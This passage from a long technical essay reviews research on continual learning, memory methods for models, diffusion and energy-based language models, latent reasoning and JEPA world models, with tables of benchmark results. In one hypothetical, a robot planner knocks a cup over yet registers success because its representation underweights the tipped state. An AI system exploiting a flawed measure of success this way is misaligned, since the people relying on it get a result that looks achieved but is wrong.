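No experiment has tested Byrnes's prediction in full, but three from 2026 come fairly close. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of text, after filtering out material above American fifth-grade level. The filtering seems to have worked, since the model's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat was that it is "a cat with two faces".

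The researchers then tried to teach it later mathematics through its context window. They wrote three worked solutions for each type of problem. These examples slightly improved its scores on primary-school problems but not on harder ones. Explanations had no effect on either.

This is what Byrnes would predict, but changing the weights didn't help much either. Reinforcement learning produced only modest gains on the harder problems, and adding harder material to the training didn't increase them. GRPO gives no signal when every attempt fails, which may partly explain this. So the experiment doesn't show that frozen weights are the cause. Li and colleagues also note that learning from context may be weaker in models of this size than in frontier models.

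A larger model did learn a little from context. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-weight model trained on text from before 1931 and then shown example programs in the modern language Python. With 100 attempts per problem, the model wrote some correct programs, but all of them were either single simple lines or small changes to an example. Its best result was a decoder for a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, which it wrote by changing a plus sign in the encoder to a minus. Larger models of this kind did better, but the improvement was slow. A few later facts had leaked into the training text, including some about the Second World War.

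In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) studied a much smaller gap. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on sums such as 4+9−8+8=13, leaving out every sum that used zero as a number, though the digit still appeared in answers such as 10. The models failed on new sums with zero, such as 3−3=0, but coped when the researchers left out other digits in the same way. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of sums with zero, and models that had first learned ordinary English needed about half as many.

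| Model | Left out of training | Taught in context | Taught by further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LittleLearner, 5 billion weights | Mathematics above grade 5 | No gain | Modest gain |
| talkie, 13 billion | Computer programming | One-line programs and small edits | Not tested |
| GPT-2 size, 124 million | Zero as a number | Not tested | Substantial gain |

A decisive experiment would use whole textbooks and fill in both of the last two columns for the same model, one trained to reason at length. If, at every model size, further training on the books worked but unlimited reading and note-taking didn't, Byrnes would have a strong case. So far the results show that small models learn very little of a new field from context, though *Introducing talkie* gives some reason to expect larger ones to learn more.

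### Notes, long contexts and new releases

Developers have mostly tried to give models lasting memory without changing their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, compares this to the diaries and whiteboards used by people who can't form new memories. ChatGPT and Claude summarize past conversations and add the summaries to the start of new ones. Coding agents load a file of project instructions. When a long task fills the context window, software compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Researchers have also trained agents to compress their own context by working on subtasks separately and keeping only a short summary of each, which made the active context about ten times smaller.

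Such notes would fix the date mistake at the start of this section. The model already understands dates, so one line about the company's format is enough. Notes are less useful when they depend on ideas the reader doesn't know. Byrnes imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser scanner. The database would contain the safe energy limits for pulsed lasers, but the reader wouldn't know what a laser was.

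A system also has to find the right note. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared ways of choosing textbook passages to help a model with mathematics, using the same number of tokens for each. Relevant propositions helped, and adding questions and answers about individual proof steps raised the average score by another 1.84 points. Random passages from the same book or chapter sometimes made no difference or lowered the score.

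A longer context window reduces the need to choose. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and one of Byrnes's commenters estimated that ten million would hold about a year of a teacher's speech. But a model may not be able to use all the text in its window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written texts, entirely from its context. Its performance on Manchu collapsed once the context included Kalamang. The model's weights hadn't changed, so freezing them doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting.

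Periodic retraining does put new lessons in the weights. For example, a company could collect successful sessions with its coding agent and add them to the training data for the next release. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this improves a model's general knowledge but doesn't give it a lasting record of the particular job it is doing. A human employee has both general knowledge and a memory of the job. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested treating the whole series of models as the learner, since ChatGPT as a product has clearly learned from its mistakes over the years. But people decided which mistakes mattered and how to train them out, so ChatGPT's improvement is weak evidence that the models could correct their mistakes alone.

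Developers can at least retrain models often. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer that chose to include a lesson in its next release might therefore do so within weeks, but it probably wouldn't include a correction that concerns one company's records.

### Changing the weights in use

A model can also train briefly on the task it has been given. MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* reports that updating a model's weights at the time of use raised accuracy on very hard puzzles to as much as six times that of methods using only the context. The largest gains came on structured patterns and unfamiliar kinds of data. This supports Byrnes's view that weight updates can do something context can't, though these puzzles are much simpler than a new field of mathematics.

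Google's Titans design makes such updates part of the network. It adds a small memory network $M$ whose weights change as the model reads. Leaving out a momentum term, each update has the form

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \eta_t\, \nabla \big\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \big\rVert^2$$

The last term measures how badly the memory predicts the value $v_t$ from the key $k_t$, so surprising text causes larger changes. The factor $\alpha_t$ makes old contents fade; at a constant 1%, they would shrink by half after 69 updates. Titans learns how to set both rates during its main training, and so learns what to store and forget.

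*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a fine-tuned Titans model stayed above 90% accuracy on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a million tokens. Its successor, Hope, stayed above 90% at ten million, whereas GPT-4 failed between 128,000 and 256,000. Hope has several groups of weights that change at different speeds, so the fast groups can absorb new material while the slow ones protect the old. When researchers added this kind of memory to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and taught it two new languages in sequence, it almost recovered its earlier performance on the first language after learning the second.

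These are good results for retention. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope's designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare Hope's lessons, and the tests didn't show whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, also doubted that Hope was enough. The largest Titans model trained from scratch had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion.

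Updating weights for each user is expensive as well. An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a million users would need 16 petabytes. Providers also save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which they couldn't easily do if everyone's weights were different. LoRA adapters are far smaller than full copies, and Google already lets business customers tune Gemini with them, but the customer has to prepare and run the training.

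Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, removes most of that training. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates an adapter for the language model from a document. It has been trained to approximate the adapter that many steps of ordinary training would produce. The document's contents then affect the model's answers without taking up space in the context window.

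A commenter challenged Byrnes with this, and he replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense. The linear algebra case suggests why. The hypernetwork's own weights are fixed, so if it had never seen linear algebra, it would have to write an adapter for ideas it couldn't interpret. It might do better by reading one chapter at a time, using each adapter to help it read the next chapter. Trying this would be a better test than checking whether the model can recall a document.

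In early 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model that learned by updating its weights during use, although it expected methods for this to appear before long. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during the year. Such predictions are hard to judge with existing tests. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that most research has asked models to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, and that the methods often fail at other tasks. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who designs tests of continual learning, says that people discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. An agent that scores 80% on both its first and hundredth days would look good on an ordinary benchmark, even though its score had not improved.

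### Would on-the-job learning make other training pointless?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats AI laboratories' spending as evidence about continual learning. The laboratories were then paying for many specialised training tasks, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI is not close if they won't, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

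Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation in which a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares slides differently, and the biologist's next small task would need another training run. A human assistant would learn both tasks from a few comments.

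One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose that training a skill in advance costs a million dollars and learning it on the job costs a thousand dollars each time. Advance training is then cheaper for any skill that more than a thousand customers need. A developer with a model that learned perfectly on the job would still train it in advance to use a browser, so spending on browser training is weak evidence of whether such a model is near. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The same calculation supports his point, because a skill needed only for one laboratory's slides would be cheaper to learn on the job.

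Another reply is that specialised training only has to produce an AI researcher good enough to invent continual learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. A reader answered that models wouldn't have to solve it alone. If they did nearly all the coding and helped analyse experiments, they could cut the remaining 5 to 15 years of work to between one and three. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years after the first partial versions, but has since become more optimistic about the pace of AI progress.

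The same reader suggested that training on enough varied tasks might teach models to learn from context in general, much as pretraining gave them common sense. Byrnes doubts this ability, but the reader's other suggestion doesn't depend on it. A large group of AI agents could notice that it lacked a skill, build training tasks for it and update its own models. If the agents needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but had 10,000 copies gathering it, they would learn the skill in a tenth of the time a person takes. This would work for skills that many copies can practise at once. The reader's own counterexample is winning a war, because a thousand copies can't be sent to fight a thousand different wars.

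## Text models that revise a whole draft

With most of the memory methods described above, the model still writes from left to right. It can recover from a mistake, as described earlier, but the wrong token stays in the text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) overstate this problem in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* when they argue that mistakes are permanent because an autoregressive model never goes back to a token. Several other designs keep text as the main training data and let the model change words it has already placed.

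### Filling in blanks

The simplest of these designs is masked diffusion. During training, software picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token of a text with that probability. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. If $z$ is the text with its blanks, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \text{ hidden}} -\ln p(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

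Dividing by $t$ adjusts for the number of blanks, so lightly and heavily masked copies count equally. The result is an upper bound on $-\ln p(x)$ for the whole text, which lets researchers compare these models with autoregressive ones on the same scale.

To write, the model starts with nothing but blanks. In every round it predicts all the missing words at once, and the software keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the rest blank. A model that fills two of six words per round might proceed like this:

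| Round | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | ___ ___ ___ in the ___ |
| 2 | She sell ___ in the ___ |
| 3 | She sell bread in the market |
| Re-mask | She ___ bread in the market |
| Refill | She sells bread in the market |

The mistake comes from round 2, when the model chose the first two words at the same time. "She sells" and "They sell" were both good openings, but the model predicted each word independently and produced "She sell". Predicting several tokens at once produced "New Angeles" in the same way. The mismatch is visible by round 3, but the basic version only fills blanks, so it can't change "sell".

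The limit comes from training. The visible words in a training example all come from the original text, so they are always right, and the model gets no practice at identifying wrong words. Teacher forcing creates much the same mismatch between training and generation in an autoregressive model. The basic masked model is arguably worse off, because it has no room to add a correction such as "sells, I mean" after it fills the last blank.

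The last two rows of the table show the usual remedy, re-masking. The software hides a word already in place and checks the probability the model assigns to it given the rest of the text. "Sell" gets a low probability between "She" and "bread", so the software leaves that position blank for the model to fill again.

### When the same word comes back

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested three re-masking methods that need no extra training. It compared them with filling blanks by confidence and never revising, using two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. With the usual setting, where the model works on 32 tokens at a time, the best method, WINO, raised top accuracy by about 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, which is within the margin of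 error.

Poor detection wasn't the reason. WINO estimates each word's probability with a shortcut, but an exact version did no better, even though it took about 14 times as many passes through the network. But when WINO blanked a word, LLaDA put the same word back 75% to 90% of the time, and Dream did so 80% to 95% of the time. These rates were nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Blanking the neighbouring words too didn't help, so the old word's influence on its neighbours doesn't seem to explain why it came back.

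Re-masking helped more when the software filled blanks in a partly random order, adding about 3.2 points of accuracy with only two extra passes. So it can repair errors that come from choosing words too quickly, like "She sell". It does little when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong word, because the check uses the same weights that produced the mistake, as in unaided review.

Frković and colleagues conclude that better revision probably requires different training. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes training a model to restore original texts from versions it filled in itself, mistakes included. Another method, described in *NAVIRA* (2026), adds an output that estimates whether each placed token is correct, then blanks the tokens with low scores. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, Yao (2026) kept the detection method fixed and found that blanking a suspicious token and predicting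 it again later scored higher than replacing it immediately.

### Starting from random words

Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of hiding them. The replacements aren't marked, so the model has to learn to check every token. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in mid-2026, works this way, starting from 256 random tokens. After each round, the software keeps the model's most confident predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. A token kept in one round can be replaced in a later one if the model's confidence in it drops.

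The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google made DiffusionGemma, writes −1, works through the calculation, finds −25 and adds a correction. DiffusionGemma also starts with −1, but changes it to −15 and then to −25 as it writes the reasoning below. Both models correct the mistake, but it remains in Gemma 4's finished text. The request puts the autoregressive model at a disadvantage because, like the star task, it requires the answer before the steps that lead to it.

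In another case, from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. It first favoured 9, which counts 400 itself, and corrected this to 8 three rounds later. On other questions it settled on an answer before the reasoning was complete, and that answer was then hard to change. The model may be able to correct itself only while it is still uncertain.

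DiffusionGemma can revise text only within a block of 256 tokens. When it finishes a block, it freezes the text and starts the next one. Its answers to problems from the 2026 AIME average 6,445 tokens, or about 25 blocks, so by the end of a solution it can't erase the beginning. To fix an early mistake, it has to write a correction, as an autoregressive model such as Gemma 4 would.

A model that is free to change every word also won't necessarily find its mistakes. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a uniform diffusion model with 7 billion weights from scratch, then let it make as many as seven extra passes over its finished answers.

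| Test, 30 questions each | Extra steps that changed a token | Tokens different at the end | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 58% | 1.0% | 1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89% | 0.2% | 0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 100% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Logical deduction | 100% | 0.1% | 0 |

Sumi kept changing words, but nearly all of them ended up as they had been. It kept almost all its right answers and fixed almost none of its wrong ones, though it had many to fix, scoring only 32.8% on the full GSM8K test. The samples are small, but only one answer in 120 changed, which suggests little self-correction.

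One reason may be that random words, like planted errors, are easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Learning to repair "She giraffe bread in the market" is poor practice for finding a plausible wrong word.

Sudoku suits these models well, because a number anywhere in the grid can rule out a number anywhere else. DiffusionGemma could change any square from the start, but it had to learn which ones to change. It solved none of the puzzles until its developers trained a small adapter on examples, which raised its success rate to 84.4% and cut the average number of rounds from about 41 to 11.

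### New evidence, old reasoning

People often have to revise a half-finished answer when they learn something new. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested whether three masked models can do this, using 150 multiple-choice questions that each require combining several facts. The models wrote their reasoning and answer over 32 rounds. After round 20, the software inserted sentences containing the facts needed for the right answer.

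In the standard procedure, the models had already settled on an answer, so they were right only 41.3% of the time. Blanking the answer at round 24 and letting them fill it in again raised accuracy to 55.6%. Blanking the reasoning as well raised it to 96.7%. The same full reset produced only 33.6% when the inserted text contained no useful facts, so the gain didn't come from another try alone. The models could use the new facts, but their earlier reasoning kept leading them back to the old answer.

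A full reset also made the models easy to mislead. When the inserted sentences supported a false answer, the models adopted it 90% of the time. On 100 questions without answer options, blanking the reasoning helped two of the models by 46 and 63 points, but the third, Dream, by only one.

Liao and Li also tried blanking only the parts of the reasoning that most affected the answer. The best version reached 70%, compared with 99% in the same test for a full reset, which discards the draft and starts again from the evidence. An autoregressive model can also start again by answering in a new context window, as MAKER did for every move.

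### Accuracy, speed and data

DiffusionGemma allows an unusually clean comparison because its weights can still generate text from left to right. In the table, all three versions reason before answering. The last two rows are averages over seven tests.

| | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
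| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

DiffusionGemma scores 19 points lower than Gemma 4 on AIME, but it recovers about 15 of those points when the same weights generate text one token at a time. This gives little support to the idea that the ability to revise makes a model more accurate. It also doesn't prove that revision makes a model less accurate, because the developers trained the diffusion mode for speed, and its shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

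DiffusionGemma needs about 12 passes to generate a block of 256 tokens. Each pass takes about three times as long as one of Gemma 4's but produces around 20 tokens instead of one. By these averages, an answer takes 2.7 seconds instead of 24. In the time Gemma 4 needs for one answer, DiffusionGemma could generate nearly nine, and the most common one could be selected. The speed advantage shrinks when a provider handles many requests at once, and beyond about 32 simultaneous users the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

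Other developers have also built diffusion models mainly for speed. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights that matches or beats the autoregressive Qwen3-8B on general tests with four times the throughput. In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of its first model and writes 1,068 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests and runs four to eight times faster. OpenAI and Anthropic built those two models for speed and have stronger ones, but Mercury 3 shows that diffusion can compete commercially.

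The evidence on learning efficiency is mixed. Kuleshov and colleagues report that, by some estimates, masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to predict text equally well, though later work has narrowed the gap. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, looks much more efficient than that. In scores collected by Ye and colleagues, it roughly ties Llama 3 8B on a broad test of knowledge (65.9% to 65.4%) and beats it on the math test GSM8K (70.3% to 48.7%), after training on 2.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. But it does worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (49.7% to 62.1%). Neither developer released its training data, so LLaDA's higher GSM8K score could come from more worked arithmetic in its training text rather than from its order of generation.

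Many developers avoid training from scratch by converting an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma started from the finished weights of Gemma 4, and its further training used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training. NVIDIA's models also started from autoregressive ones. These systems mostly no longer generate text left to right, but much of their knowledge still comes from next-token training.

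### Scoring the whole text

An energy-based model scores complete texts, like the whole-sequence models described earlier, but with the sign reversed. The score $E(x)$, called the energy, is low for good texts and high for bad ones, and the probabilities are

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The sum $Z$ has one term for every possible text, which makes $V^T$ terms for texts of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. An autoregressive model must also make its probabilities add up to one, but it does so one token at a time, with $V$ terms at each step and $V \times T$ in total. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million terms, compared with about $10^{4699}$ for $Z$, which is more than any computer could ever add up. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two to paying a debt in instalments or all at once.

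The appeal is that a model can judge and revise a draft without knowing $Z$, which cancels when one compares two texts:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x')} = e^{E(x') - E(x)}$$

If "She sell bread in the market" has an energy of 5 and "She sells bread in the market" has an energy of 3, the second sentence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. A program can therefore improve a draft by trying changes and keeping those that lower the energy. No token is final, so LeCun's argument about compounding errors doesn't apply in its original form.

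The search can still get stuck. Suppose the story is about two people, so "They sell" has an energy of 1, while "She sell" and "They sells" both have 5. From "She sells", at 3, changing either word alone raises the energy, so a program that accepts only lower-energy revisions will never reach "They sell". In a long argument, the right revision might require changing a hundred words at once. Liao and Li's masked models had a similar problem when their old reasoning kept leading them back to the old answer.

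The model also has to learn an energy that is low for the right texts. Miranda points out that Lean already works as a hand-built energy function, with an energy of zero for a valid proof and infinity for an invalid one. Lean is perfectly reliable for checking proofs but of little help in guiding a search, because a proof with one small gap gets the same score as nonsense. A learned energy could give partial credit, but it would sometimes be wrong, and the search could then favor texts that wrongly receive a low energy.

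Miranda cites a 2025 paper by Gladstone and colleagues that presents energy-based transformers as "scalable learners and thinkers", but treats the most important question as still open, namely which kind of model makes fewer errors when both have the same size, data and computation. Miranda's group plans to start by converting a pretrained language model into an energy-based one, to keep what the model has already learned. Whole-sequence training has reduced incoherence before, which is encouraging, but incoherence is easier to spot than a false step in a fluent proof.

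### Reasoning in vectors before writing

A model can also revise its thinking before it writes anything. Wyatt and colleagues use the term latent reasoning for methods that generate a series of internal vectors, either instead of tokens or alongside them. In one version, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. In another, it runs the text through the same layers several times before choosing a word. A 20-layer network that loops eight times performs 160 sequential steps with the weights of only 20 layers, and it could loop more often on harder problems. This lets a model work out more before its next token.

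A vector can also carry far more than the 16 bits or so of a single token. One with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could hold over 65,000 bits, though a model would use only part of that. DiffusionGemma already does something similar by passing a vector that summarises all the probabilities from one round to the next. If it gives "sell" a probability of 51% and "sells" 49%, passing on only the word "sell" would hide how close the choice was.

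However, nobody can read intermediate steps that are vectors, so neither a person nor a proof checker can find the one that went wrong. Training is also harder, because books contain some written reasoning for a model to copy but no internal vectors, and Magen and colleagues showed that some functions are very hard to learn from questions and answers alone. Words may help keep a long calculation accurate too, because writing "408" discards any small errors in the model's internal numbers, whereas errors in a chain of vectors can build up.

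Liu and colleagues compared models that predict a summary of the next four tokens with ordinary models given two extra layers to match their size. Averaged over four collections of text, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) was 84.8 for their smallest model, compared with 99.1 for the ordinary one, and 26.4 compared with 30.0 for the largest. Because the sizes matched, the improvement doesn't come just from having more weights. This is evidence that predicting ideas as well as words helps a model learn, but a model that is better at predicting text may not be better at detecting that its plan has failed.

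### Compared with a second draft

An autoregressive model can revise a whole draft by writing a second one with the first in its context. It can use the end of the first draft while rewriting the beginning, so it has much of the two-way context that diffusion provides. It can also write down what was wrong with the first draft before starting the second. Kumar and colleagues found that, with the right training, the second attempt can be better than the first.

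Diffusion takes less compute when little has to change. To correct one word in a 256-token program, an autoregressive model that regenerates the whole program needs 256 passes. DiffusionGemma corrected a short program in two or three passes, which even at three times the compute per pass is less than a twentieth of the total compute. However, coding agents avoid most of the regeneration by issuing a command to replace one line.

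Diffusion doesn't seem to give models a special ability to detect which words are wrong. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to partly predict whether its program would work. The signal from one autoregressive model was nearly as clear as the signal from the diffusion models. Given a working program and a faulty one, that model's classifier would rank the working one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A diffusion model could act on such a signal while it can still change any part of the program, but the researchers' attempts to use the signal did not establish how to turn it into a useful repair.

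The best test would run DiffusionGemma's weights in both modes with the same computing time, and count how many wrong answers each mode corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Diffusion's measured advantage so far is speed. Without that test, the evidence that it is better at self-correction comes mainly from examples like the sum that began at −1.

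## Building intelligence on something other than text prediction

A diffusion model that revises its whole draft still gets most of its knowledge from text. LeCun, Silver and Byrnes each propose a different way for machines to learn and to detect their own mistakes. LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by watching the world, Silver by acting in it, and Byrnes by a method closer to the brain's.

### The child and the dishwasher

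LeCun made his case in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, around the time he left Meta. According to The Decoder, he said a language model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has encountered far fewer words but has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, as much data as the largest language models are trained on. Children learn within months that dropped objects fall and hidden objects still exist, yet no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

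The figures are rough. LeCun puts the optic nerve's data rate at 20 megabytes a second, which would deliver $10^{14}$ bytes in about 1,400 hours, but a four-year-old has been awake more than ten times that long. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, since each second of vision mostly repeats the one before. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

Driving raises a similar problem, since people learn it with far less practice than Waymo's system. According to Transformer, that system has driven billions of virtual miles in addition to its real ones, yet it can still drive in circles for no clear reason. But Waymo's system isn't a language model, and it does learn from experience, so the comparison counts against current machine learning in general. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters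 in the human world, rather than better learners overall. Newborns a few minutes old, for example, prefer to look at face-like shapes.

Brown compared next-token training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complex results. His evidence was that models could solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was slowing. Mathematical results in 2026 support his view, but they don't address LeCun's argument, which uses physical examples. If general intelligence means the ability to do mental tasks, a machine doesn't have to be able to load a dishwasher, but it does have to understand how objects behave.

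### Predicting a summary of what comes next

LeCun's technical objection is that a text model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A small 256×256 colour image has more than $10^{473,000}$ possible versions. That number alone doesn't make prediction impossible, because the chain rule already lets language models handle $10^{4699}$ possible texts. LeCun's better point is that most visual detail is both unpredictable and useless, yet a model that predicts pixels has to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

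A JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder $E$, turns each image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, called its representation. A second network, the predictor $P$, takes that list and an action $a_t$, and predicts the representation of the next image. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) gives the training objective of LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA:

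$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad z_t = E(o_t)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions are from the real representations. Training adjusts both networks, so the encoder can omit the leaves and keep whatever helps with prediction.

Without the second term, the encoder could turn every image into the same list of zeros. The predictor could then always answer zeros and never be wrong, but the representation would contain no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse. SIGReg prevents it by penalising representations whose spread departs from a bell curve in any direction. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) explains that the software checks this along randomly chosen directions. To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2 instead takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder. That copy's weights slowly follow the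 first copy's, and training can't adjust them directly to make the targets easier to predict.

A representation can avoid collapse and still lose information the task needs. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three common guards, including both of these, on a task with cups. All three prevented collapse but mixed tipped cups with upright ones. Suppose the goal is an upright cup on a mark, and in the representation, being tipped over adds only 0.1 to the distance from the goal, while each centimetre off the mark adds 1. A planner would then rate a tipped cup on the mark as closer to the goal than an upright one a centimetre away, so it would knock the cup over and register success.

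Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found that a representation can contain such information even when it barely affects the distances between representations. Planning improved when they made those distances track the distances between the true states of the scene. But the true states had to come from outside during training, so people were telling the model what mattered. LeCun has said, in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that a JEPA system can only accomplish the goals it is given. How reassuring that is depends on how well the system measures its distance from the goal.

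### A robot that looks again after every move

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, applied the idea to real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder with a billion weights to predict the representations of hidden patches in more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements.

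To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_T} \lVert P(a_1, \ldots, a_T;\, z_{\text{now}}) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

The software samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and does this ten times. The robot then makes one move, takes a new picture and plans again.

The system can therefore correct itself at two points. Before moving, it rejects actions with bad predicted results. After moving, it uses a new picture to find the arm's actual position, so the last prediction's error doesn't carry over into the next plan. The researchers compared the system with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, in two laboratories that were in neither model's training data.

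| Task, 20 trials each | Octo, by imitation | V-JEPA 2, by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did much better with cups, though the two models also had different training data. The robot succeeded more often at placing boxes than at grasping them in a separate test, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of steps.

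Assran and colleagues also planned actions with Cosmos, a model that generates video. In the same laboratory, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 50% with a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. These results support LeCun's argument for predicting summaries, but V-JEPA 2's speed also let it consider ten times as many candidates, which may explain part of its advantage.

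The system needed a lot of help. For picking and placing, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and they tried different camera positions until one worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. The predictor is also autoregressive, since it predicts each state from the ones before, and it trains partly by teacher forcing. Assran and colleagues say its errors accumulate over longer predictions, which is LeCun's complaint about language models. New observations stop the errors from accumulating, much as a failed test does for a coding agent.

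V-JEPA 2 doesn't match a child's efficiency either. Its million hours of training video are about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. Its weights also stay fixed during use, so it repeats its mistakes. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) mentions a variant, AdaJEPA, that adapts during use, which is the part of self-correction V-JEPA 2 lacks.

### What AMI Labs has shown

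LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article says research from LeCun's circle in May supported the JEPA objective but found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper and runs AMI's work on world models, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products. AMI has partnerships to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

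The newest claim comes from a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on October 29. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, they say that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be good evidence of the small model's efficiency, but it wouldn't show that the model can reason, converse or find its own mistakes. AMI has shown no general assistant that could be compared with Claude or GPT-6.

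Generative video has done better than LeCun's argument suggests. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of video consistent in three dimensions. But World Labs has said that such systems, including one of its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is", as quoted by Transformer. For example, a generated street can look right from above but stop making sense when someone tries to drive down it.

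### Learning from wins and losses

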